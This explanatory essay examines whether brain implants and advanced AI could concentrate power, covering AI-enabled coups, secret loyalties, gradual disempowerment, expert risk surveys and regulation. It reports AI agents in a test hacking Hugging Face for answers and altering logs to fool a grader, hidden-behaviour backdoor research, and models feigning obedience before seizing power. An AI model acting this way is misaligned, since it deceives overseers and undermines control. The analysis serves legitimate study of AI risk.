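History only partly supports the premise that hidden dissent brings down totalitarian rule. 80,000 Hours gives three causes of its collapse: outside enemies, internal resistance and political change when a leader dies. Implants in ordinary citizens would mainly affect resistance. After Stalin and Mao died, the changes came from senior officials, and officials like these would control the implants. Rafferty cites Romania in 1989 as a popular uprising, but a reader of the forum post described it as mainly a coup by the security services and argued that revolts succeed only when part of the elite changes sides.

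To prevent that, a dictator would have to put implants in the elite as well, and perhaps in the heir. Even then, someone must decide what the implants enforce, and that person can die or change their mind.

The premise about reading has some support, but only for tasks much simpler than detecting an opinion that someone wants to conceal. Implants can decode sentences that cooperative volunteers imagine on request. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin reported a decoder that recovered the gist of stories from brain scans. It needed about 16 hours of recordings from each person and did barely better than chance on people it hadn't been trained on. Participants could also spoil its output by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

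Readers of the forum post had expected this sort of difficulty, because each brain represents complex ideas in its own way. One suggested watching whether Neuralink's decoders could work on people they weren't trained on, since a system trained on a few people would be much easier to impose on millions. Neuralink has reported transferring a decoder between one pair of participants, but brains represent intended movements much more similarly than they represent political opinions.

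Even a good detector of dissent would make many mistakes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1 percent of a country's 10 million adults are dissidents and a device judges 95 percent of people correctly. It would catch 95,000 dissidents but also accuse 495,000 loyal people, so about five in six of the accused would be innocent. A dictator might use such a test anyway, though a court should reject it. Stalin's police arrested enormous numbers of innocent people, and fear of arrest kept others quiet. A detector could likewise silence many people if they believed it worked, even if it didn't.

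Punishing people through an implant would be much easier than changing what they think. Stimulating some brain areas can cause fear or distress, and a torturer would not need much precision. Punishing a particular thought is harder, because the device would have to detect it first. One reader suspected that people would learn to think about resistance in ways the device did not punish.

The evidence that implants could control loyalty is even weaker. Two of the studies that Rafferty cites on conditioning behaviour used mice with neurons genetically altered to respond to light. The closest human evidence comes from treating depression. In 2021, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, described a woman whose implant detected brain activity linked to her symptoms and responded with stimulation. Her doctors had first spent ten days testing different sites in her brain. The treatment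 improved her mood, but nothing yet shows that a device can create lasting loyalty to a particular leader or government.

### Mass adoption and the alternatives to it

Readers of the post also pointed out that the argument depends on a device that is cheap, precise, able to both read and write, and present in nearly everyone. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) states that BCIs are not yet used to augment normal brain function, so healthy people have no reason to get one. Regulators might also restrict surgical implants to medical use. Rafferty's second step requires a government to control roughly a fifth of its population through BCIs. In a country of 50 million, that is 10 million people. Implanting them all would take 500 years at the rate of 20,000 a year that Neuralink hopes to reach by 2031.

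Medical regulation would protect people in countries that kept it, but a dictator could change the rules. Rafferty also doubts that other countries could keep the technology from such a government, since BCIs need nothing as scarce as enriched uranium and anyone could take apart a consumer product to copy it. Rafferty underestimates how hard it is to make implants that last for years in the body and to operate on millions of people. The argument is more convincing for headsets, which need no surgery.

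A regime might not need mass adoption. Because it depends so heavily on its elite, it could test only a few thousand generals, ministers and bodyguards. 80,000 Hours worries that better lie detection, perhaps using brain imaging, would help a regime appoint only true believers. These tests could use a scanner instead of an implant. The technology would still have to work on people determined to lie, but testing the elite is a more realistic danger than putting implants in the whole population.

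Ordinary surveillance may be enough to sustain a tyranny. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years without reading anyone's brain. 80,000 Hours suggests that most, and possibly all, plausible routes to permanent totalitarianism involve advanced AI, which could monitor a population, run the security forces and keep pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator's death. That would address succession, the problem implants do least to solve. If AI can do all this, the risk of permanent tyranny may be much larger, but implants would add little to it.

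Headsets also let an employer impose brain monitoring on a large workforce without waiting for surgery to become cheap. Bailey reports in *Who Owns Your Brain Data?* that China's state electricity grid company requires tens of thousands of workers to wear helmets that measure brainwaves to detect fatigue, though fatigue is far easier to detect than disloyalty.

### Steering towards safer devices

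Rafferty considers several defences and is not confident in any of them. Governments could ban BCIs for healthy people or make them socially unacceptable, as treaties have done with landmines and chemical weapons. But governments often suspend inconvenient protections in a crisis. An electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics, could free people by disabling their implants, but it could also silence people who rely on implants to speak and shut down nearby hospitals. Cyberattacks could disable implants more selectively, but only if the implants had security flaws, which criminals and governments could also exploit.

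Developers could also try to build the most beneficial or risk-reducing neurotechnologies before the others, an approach called differential neurotechnology development. Its advocates propose better forecasting, open-source software that outsiders can inspect, and a shared pool of patents so that no single company can control the field. In 2022 they estimated that the world spent about $4 billion a year developing neurotechnology for the brain and spinal cord, excluding drugs, and found almost no projects aimed at differential development.

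A reader of the forum post proposed one version of the idea, which was to encourage good consumer headsets that mainly read brain activity. If people were satisfied with these, fewer would want implants that could also alter brain activity. Rafferty replied in the 2021 paper that the headsets might instead increase demand for implants by showing people what was possible.

A bigger problem with the proposal is that a cheap headset that reads brain activity well and needs no surgery would suit mass surveillance better than any implant. It would reduce the danger of forced stimulation but make it easier to watch everyone. But people can take headsets off, so a government would have to keep checking that they were wearing them.

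Accurate brain reading could also have benefits. Several readers of the post, and 80,000 Hours, noted that reliable lie detection would let people prove their honesty when the stakes were high. National leaders could show they had no secret weapons programme, which would make arms treaties easier to enforce. This would require testing only a few consenting officials, so it does not justify putting devices on the whole population.

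Safer design therefore depends more on what someone who seized control of the company could do with a device than on whether it reads or writes. A speech implant that keeps no recordings would leave a regime none to seize. A stimulator with limits built into its hardware could not be turned into an instrument of torture by a software update. Companies could adopt both designs now, though doing so would somewhat limit their research and make their devices less flexible. A regime could still order a different model, but it would have to operate on people again to install it.

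## How advanced AI could concentrate power, and the checks proposed

A dictator who could read every subject's mind would still need people to carry out orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike. In March 1920 a group of German officers and nationalists seized Berlin, but a general strike and civil servants' refusal to work for them ended the coup within days. Business owners also need staff and customers. This dependence has given those at the top a reason to keep many others at least partly satisfied, though tyranny and monopoly have still occurred. Advanced AI could remove that reason by doing the work these people do.

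### AI-enabled coups

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI instead of human supporters. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, assesses this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. According to the paper, heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to attempt such a coup, even in an established democracy, and three developments would help them.

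AI could concentrate power by giving a single leader a loyal workforce. Rulers need the support of human soldiers and officials, who can withdraw it. If machines did those jobs, a ruler might only need them to put personal orders above the law, and this could happen without anyone planning a coup. Forethought describes a scenario in which a government facing an international crisis buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody decides which they should follow when the two conflict.

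A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. If the loyalty were open, legislators and journalists could object to it. Forethought worries most about secret loyalties to the leaders of AI companies, because these companies use AI to help build AI, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation of systems to the next.

Evidence that AI models can have hidden dispositions comes from laboratory experiments. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. That behaviour is much simpler than secretly pursuing one person's interests for years. In a milder, public case in February 2025, users discovered that Musk's company xAI had instructed its chatbot Grok to ignore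 sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and withdrew the instruction. Users found it because Grok would repeat its written instructions when asked, but a loyalty instilled through training would not appear in those instructions.

The other development is exclusive access. If only a few people could use AI systems far better than any human expert at strategy, persuasion, cyberattack and weapons research, they could gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. This danger depends least on governments adopting AI, because no army or ministry would have to use the systems.

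All three dangers require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published its assessment. Part of that gap has since closed. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without human involvement. No country has handed over its army or police to machines, so an AI workforce loyal to one ruler is still a forecast. A company already has a weak form of exclusive access whenever it uses a model it has not released.

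A successful coup might be unusually hard to undo. The new ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped, and succession would no longer be a weak point because AI could carry on the ruler's aims.

### How a small lead could grow

A company or country could also become dominant without breaking any law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, explains how. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the total people can do. Once the two totals are comparable, they expect technology, and then industry, to advance far faster than before.

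If AI did most of the work, a larger share of income would go to the owners of companies, data centres and land, and ownership is already much less equal than income. People without property would also lose the usual way of acquiring it, which is to work and save.

Early leads could widen as well. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy's size at time t might be e^t. Growth is faster than exponential if the growth rate itself keeps rising, as it does when the size is e^(t²). Suppose two groups follow this same curve but one is c periods ahead. The leader is then larger by a factor of:

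e^((t + c)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2ct + c²)

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a head start of one period. If a period lasts a year, the gap between today's leading AI companies is closer to a quarter of a period.

| Type of growth and head start | Leader's size relative to the other group at the start | After one period | After two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, one period ahead | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
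| Faster than exponential, one period ahead | 2.7 times | 20 times | 148 times |
| Faster than exponential, a quarter of a period ahead | 1.06 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |

With faster-than-exponential growth, a group that starts 6 percent ahead becomes almost three times as large as the group behind it in two periods. But the lagging group reaches any given size only a quarter of a period after the leader, so a three-month gap does not widen. The difference in size matters if the leader can use those months to stop others from following. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might secure scarce minerals and sites for generating electricity, file patents on a huge scale, or get rules written in its favour.

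The model leaves out much of what usually helps followers, such as copying the leader, hiring its staff and buying its products. Mines and factories also cannot expand as fast as software. The example shows that a small lead could become decisive under certain conditions, but not how likely those conditions are.

### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower route that requires neither a plot nor a sudden jump in what AI can do. They argue that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. By the figures they use, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and labour's share stayed around 60 percent for over a century.

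If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs, every company has a reason to replace its staff, and companies that don't will lose business to competitors that do. People then earn less, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from automation can use some of that money to lobby for more automation.

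In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, many people could stay comfortable, and even grow richer, while losing their say over how society uses its resources. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities. At first these changes would probably concentrate power in the owners of AI. Later the owners might lose that power too, if they had delegated so many decisions to AI that they could no longer direct it.

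Oil-rich countries provide a rough test of the theory. Many of their governments collect little tax from citizens and give them little say, as the theory predicts. But Norway was a firm democracy before it found oil and remains one, which suggests rights established before the money arrives can survive it. The comparison is imperfect because the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians as nurses, teachers and soldiers.

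*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress alongside a gradual loss of human influence. Voters could interrupt either one, since people who lose their wages could still vote to tax AI profits or reserve some jobs for humans. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence. They argue persuasively about the pressures on companies and governments, but much less persuasively that the loss would be permanent.

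### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks, including one they call power centralization. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

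| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | Chance with practical safeguards | Experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

Power centralization had a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, only 0.02 below the highest score. The experts expected practical safeguards to help less with it than with some other dangers. With safeguards, their estimate for power centralization fell by 7 percentage points, while their estimate for reckless competition between developers fell by about 10, from 16.6 percent to 7. One participant explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, an advantage that technical measures alone can't easily reverse.

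The 18 percent figure covers more than the chance of a dictatorship, because the study counted as a catastrophe any outcome with more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or political harm on the scale of global democratic collapse. A single severe hurricane can cost the United States more than $100 billion. The study's definition of power centralization also included unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking mainly of inequality.

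The sample probably overrepresents people worried about AI. Many participants had volunteered or been recommended by colleagues, and 79 percent were from Europe or North America. All were specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe, even with safeguards. The study is better evidence that specialists rank concentrated power alongside weapons and cyberattacks than it is for any specific probability.

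### Loss of control, close rivals and slow institutions

If nobody can control the most capable AI, it may matter little who owns it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model, its AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents believed some of the test answers were there, and they later altered records of their activity to fool the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A would-be dictator may find such systems as hard to control as anyone else would.

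That is a good reason to work on control first, but success would not remove the danger of a coup, because a small group trying to seize power would need an AI that reliably does what its owner wants. Forethought adds that a system which only pretended to be obedient might help with a coup and then take power from the coup's leaders. Research on controlling AI therefore protects the public only if developers also make their systems obey the law as well as their owners.

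Close competition is a better defence against exclusive access. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly at the frontier, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. Such quick changes make a lasting monopoly look unlikely for now, but a lead could become decisive if AI began to improve itself without human help.

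Institutions may slow the process too. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous.

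Slow adoption is an encouraging check on armies and ministries, where procurement rules, professional habits and staff objections can delay new technology. But a leader who wants loyal machines has a reason to remove those obstacles, and DOGE's cuts in early 2025 showed how quickly a government can dismiss its own experts. Slow adoption does even less to limit a company with exclusive access, which can use its best model internally without waiting for anyone else. Slow adoption is therefore most valuable if legislators use the extra time to write binding rules.

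### Rules, audits and several suppliers

A model specification sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. Forethought wants these specifications to require AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup or with inserting secret loyalties into other systems. It also wants companies to publish them, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic already tells its models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But the constitution doesn't fully cover some models that the company trains for specialised uses.

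Published rules are easy to adopt and give outsiders a standard to test against. They don't settle hard cases, because someone preparing a coup may begin with legal activities such as lobbying. Forethought therefore also wants companies to log how people use their systems and look for suspicious patterns over many sessions. This would help detect plots, but companies would also learn a great deal about their customers from the logs, so someone outside the company should control access to them.

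A model with a secret loyalty might follow its published rules in every test, so auditors would need to examine its internal workings, its training data and the code used to train it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A company determined to deceive auditors would hide a loyalty more carefully than the researchers hid the objective, so passing an audit could not prove that a model had no secret loyalty.

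Companies can also make secret loyalties harder to insert by dividing the stages of training among different teams, having several people review all the code, and recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that any later tampering could be detected. Forethought stresses that these controls must bind senior executives, who are most able to override them.

Governments could reduce the damage from a disloyal AI system by buying from several companies and having the products monitor one another. This would protect a state against a treacherous supplier, provided the products did not share the same underlying model, but it would do little to stop a president who betrayed the state by giving every supplier the same instructions. Forethought therefore also proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Of its proposals, this one deals most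 directly with loyal AI workforces, and legislators could adopt it before any such workforce exists.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees.

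Evaluators inside a company can see how it uses its unreleased models, which cannot be learned from tests of a finished product. This makes them one of the few checks on the company's exclusive access to these models, but only if they see enough and are free to criticise the company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

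Money and personal ties raise questions about the independence of AI evaluators. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative reports that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a financial reason not to upset Anthropic.

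Financial auditors face the same temptation, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a public board to inspect them. A similar body could choose AI evaluators and pay them from a levy on the companies. The Frontier Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in July, would do part of this by letting the Commerce Department license independent assessors. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend AI development at a company whose actions posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

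On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail.

| Proposal | Power it could limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training, internal use and release, and public reports of serious incidents | Secret use of powerful models | Companies can write assessments that reveal little |
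| Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model | A company's freedom to ignore dangers | Officials could misuse the power to block |
| Independent evaluators inside companies | Exclusive access and secret loyalties | Companies may restrict what evaluators see |
| A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | A lead that feeds on itself | Foreign rivals may not wait |
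| Safety and security standards that rise with a model's abilities | Reckless development | A safe, secure model may still serve one person |

The proposals would limit companies much more than governments. None would stop a head of state from demanding AI that obeys his or her personal orders over the law, and the power to block models could give an unscrupulous administration a new way to threaten developers. A waiting period for all companies would not change their ranking, but it would slow any runaway growth in the leader's advantage and give people time to study each model. Anthropic is testing a 14-day waiting period, during which it may still use the new model for safety research.

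Some critics consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Mowshowitz supports mandatory tests and reports but doubts they would be very effective, since a company could comply with the law's wording while avoiding its purpose.

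Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its regulator and uses the rules for its own benefit. Sacks told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to slow down if they wished but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want regulation to block new competitors.

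Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues on economic grounds that a large firm can absorb the cost of an audit more easily than a start-up, because an audit costs much the same whatever the company's size. A hypothetical $20 million audit would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 billion and 20 percent at one with revenue of $100 million. The article also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated US airlines and did not approve a new major carrier in 40 years.

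This objection is strong against rules for everyone but weaker against rules that exempt small firms. Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend regulating large developers as companies, since rules based on a model's characteristics soon go out of date. Their approach also suits concerns about concentrated power because it can cover what a company does with models it never releases. A start-up would then pay for audits only after it had grown large, although the prospect of that cost might still discourage investors.

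Townhall also complained that the September essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits. In November Amodei wrote that companies should stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they follow the regulations. He also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas. Those positions are hard to explain as an attempt to avoid responsibility, though Anthropic could still benefit from rules that burden its rivals.

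Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But if only one company slows down, it may just hand the lead to a less cautious rival. Sacks is also right that a private agreement between competitors about how fast to work would resemble a cartel. A public law is the better way to set a common pace, because legislators can debate it and courts can review it.

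A law still leaves open who controls the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about making AI trustworthy but had said nothing about the officials who could shut it down. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and giving companies a quick appeal to a court would reduce the risk that officials misuse this power, while still letting them act in an emergency.

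Congress may pass some of these measures, but a comprehensive law faces a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November elections, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures with support in both parties, such as tighter security for AI models and perhaps whistleblower protections. Whistleblowers would be especially useful against secret loyalties, since employees may be the first to notice that something is wrong.

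### Bargaining over data, and public research

Companies need data to train AI, so the people who supply it might be able to demand something in return. In 2018 Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and colleagues proposed treating data as labour and forming unions to bargain over it. One person's data is worth very little to a company, but a union could threaten to withhold the data of millions of people.

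Organised workers have won some terms on AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood screenwriters got a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Authors also sued Anthropic over its use of pirated books, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, although the judge had ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was fair use.

Collective bargaining could help reduce economic concentration by spreading some of AI's profits. It probably could not prevent a coup or give the public much say over the most powerful models. Companies already hold enormous archives of data and can train on AI-generated material, so a data strike might come too late. A strike would work best where developers still need new recordings from identifiable groups of people.

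A public research commons would give universities and other independent groups shared computing power, data and models. The US National Science Foundation began piloting one, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2024. A commons could train auditors whose careers do not depend on AI companies, and help researchers develop better tests for hidden loyalties. It would need vastly more computing power to match the leading companies, and companies themselves supply much of what the pilot offers.

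MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the supply chain for advanced chips across several democratic countries. That would make it harder for one government to seize everything at once. But several countries would then have to protect the most dangerous systems from theft.

### Restricting dangerous systems and spreading power

The safest way to stop terrorists from misusing an AI model may be to let very few people use it, but those few then have an advantage over everyone else. Freedom Bunker reports, for example, that Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. The delay protects the public from criminals, but it also extends the time when only the company's staff and chosen partners can use its best systems.

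The opposite policy, releasing everything openly, would prevent exclusive access. It would also give the same capabilities to people who want to build weapons or attack hospitals, and nobody could recall a model once others had copied it. Open release therefore makes sense for most AI systems, but not for the few that could help someone kill many people.

Forethought proposes sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties, such as auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of different branches of government. A simple model shows why a small number might be best. Suppose n independent groups have access to a dangerous system. Each has a probability a of trying to seize power with it, and each of the others would stop the attempt with probability d. If a is small, the chance of a successful seizure is roughly:

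n × a × (1 − d)^(n − 1)

If each group also has a probability q of letting the system leak to criminals, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

The following figures are invented, with a at 5 percent, d at 70 percent and q at 1 percent.

| Groups with access | Chance of a successful seizure of power | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 3% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 9.6% |

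Going from one group to three cuts the risk of a power seizure by more than 3 percentage points and raises the risk of a leak by about 2. Going from three to ten raises the risk of a leak by almost 7 points and adds much less protection against a seizure. If a leak would do far more harm than a seizure, even three groups may be too many.

Independence also matters in the model. If one president could command all three groups, none could be relied on to stop that president, so the risk of a seizure of power could return to 5 percent while the risk of a leak stayed at 3 percent. Giving copies of a system to three agencies under the same minister could therefore be worse than leaving it with one agency. Opposition legislators, courts, allied governments and outside auditors are better choices for access because they owe their positions to different people.

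Forethought would share some AI capabilities more widely than others. It thinks most strategic advice from AI should be widely available, because a planning tool is most dangerous when only one side has it. Tools for finding software flaws should go first to the people who defend important computer systems, so that they have time to fix the flaws. Employees and auditors should have access to AI that does AI research, so that nobody can use it to give AI systems loyalties that others cannot detect. Military capabilities should stay restricted, and several public bodies should oversee them.

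The same conflict affects proposals for a single national AI project. Combining the leading companies could ease the race between them and make their models easier to protect from foreign spies. It would also remove the rivals best able to audit the project's systems and leave the government and armed forces dependent on one supplier. Forethought advises against such a project unless other dangers make it necessary, and would then require oversight by legislators, courts and preferably allies. Those bodies would need their own technical staff and access before the project began, because its leaders would have little reason to grant these later.

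## Would brain implants spread AI power or concentrate it?

Forethought would give a few independent bodies access to the most dangerous AI systems. Elon Musk has proposed sharing power far more widely by connecting AI to the brains of billions of people. Neuralink could help prevent concentrated power if he is right, but implants could instead give the companies that already own powerful AI a direct connection to their users' brains.

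### Musk's and Altman's case for a merge

Musk explained his reasoning in 2017 to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He expected AI to far surpass human intelligence, after which a small group might monopolize it or nobody might be able to control it. To illustrate the danger of monopoly, he said that a single Superman with Hitler's personality could dominate everyone else, but not if everyone came from Superman's home planet.

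Musk's earlier remedy was OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that he and Sam Altman helped found in 2015. It was meant to publish its discoveries so that no developer could get far ahead of the others.

Musk intended Neuralink to speed up communication between people and computers. People type on their phones with two thumbs, and he thought an advanced AI would act without waiting for them. He also thought AI would be more likely to turn on people the more separate it was from them. A much faster interface, in his view, would make AI feel like part of the user's own mind. He compared this to the link between the cortex, which handles reasoning, and the limbic system, which produces urges such as hunger. Anyone who wanted this extension could have it, and the resulting "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" would decide the future together. When Urban pointed out that computers would still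 think far faster than people, Musk conceded that the interface would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". By July 2020 he had shortened the idea to "If you can't beat em, join em", which he described as Neuralink's mission statement, according to Stanford University's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*.

In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merge with AI was "probably our best-case scenario". He used "merge" loosely, to mean either electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, because phones directed what people did and search engines determined what they thought. This is a weak argument that a merge would spread power, because the phones and search engines in his example give a few companies influence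 over billions of people.

Musk still makes the argument about speed. In September 2026 he told Chinese state television that people communicate at about 100 bits per second at most and computers at trillions, so an AI talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree. He said any technology that sped up human communication would improve alignment, meaning how well AI does what people want, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). He also accepts that today's devices fall far short of what he has in mind, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

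Musk sounds less hopeful about the outcome, though. In July he told *The Economist* he doubted that humans would still be in control in ten years, according to a summary posted by SmokingJoe (2026) in *Elon Musk on AI*. He proposed that rival AI companies test one another's most advanced models for a week or two before release, which would not require implants.

Altman now describes a more gradual change. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" (TechRadar, *We are past the event horizon*). In May 2026 he said OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not replacements for them (The Nation, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*). The title of an October interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), suggests that he shares Musk's dislike of that prospect. In the interview he admitted that the AI industry had explained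 poorly why the technology was worth its dangers, including people's fear of losing control over their own future.

### Who owns the AI at the other end

In Musk's plan, the implant would connect each brain to a customized AI system in the cloud, which means on a company's servers. So a user could own the implant and still have to rent the AI. The company could raise the price, replace the model or close the account. It could also slant the answers, as xAI did when it told Grok to ignore certain criticism of Musk and Trump. Users might find such changes harder to notice if the AI felt like part of their own thinking, as Musk hopes it will.

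OpenAI's history shows that a founder's promise to share may be unreliable. The laboratory stopped publishing the details of its best models years ago, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) calls it OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for its investors. Musk himself has sued over the change. If the founders could not keep one laboratory to its original purpose, users of a future implant should want a law or contract that guarantees their access to AI.

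Ownership also determines how much AI each person gets. An interface affects how fast someone can give instructions, but computing power limits how much work the AI does in response. Suppose a company runs a million copies of its best model for itself and gives each customer the use of one. If implants let customers give instructions ten times faster, the company still has a million times as many copies as any customer. Musk's comparison with Superman requires people to have roughly equal powers, which a faster connection does not provide.

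Models that people can download and run on their own computers would come closer to Musk's aim, because the developer could not withdraw or secretly alter a copy someone already had. However, nobody can recall a dangerous model, and few people own enough hardware to run the largest ones. People can use these models with a keyboard, so AI power could spread widely without implants. Implants would not spread it if a few companies kept control of the models.

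The Nation's article questions who will own the computers and who will get to merge, and predicts that rich technologists will never let the masses join them. It mainly criticizes mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind into software, which is far more speculative than an implant. The prediction is also doubtful for a commercial product, since companies usually make more money by selling to millions of people than by excluding them. The concern about ownership would remain, however, because a company could sell implants to everyone and still own the servers.

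### Who could have an implant

Only about 100 people worldwide had received an implanted BCI in clinical trials by October 2026, according to Infobae. For them, implants spread power. Noland Arbaugh's implant moves a cursor, although Vance wrote that he would have AI "fused right into his brain". The cursor gives him the same access to a chatbot that other people get with a mouse, which matters a great deal to someone who cannot use one. The Stanford researcher Krishna Shenoy said his work aimed to restore a digital existence to people with "the worst afflictions and the most need".

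Healthy people face the same surgery with much less to gain. Will Biederman, who designed a chip that Neuralink licensed for its early devices, told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in the head. His new company, Bridge Neurotech, is developing a wearable device that uses ultrasound to track blood flow in the brain. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that Altman has said he would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it, but would not have anything implanted in his head.

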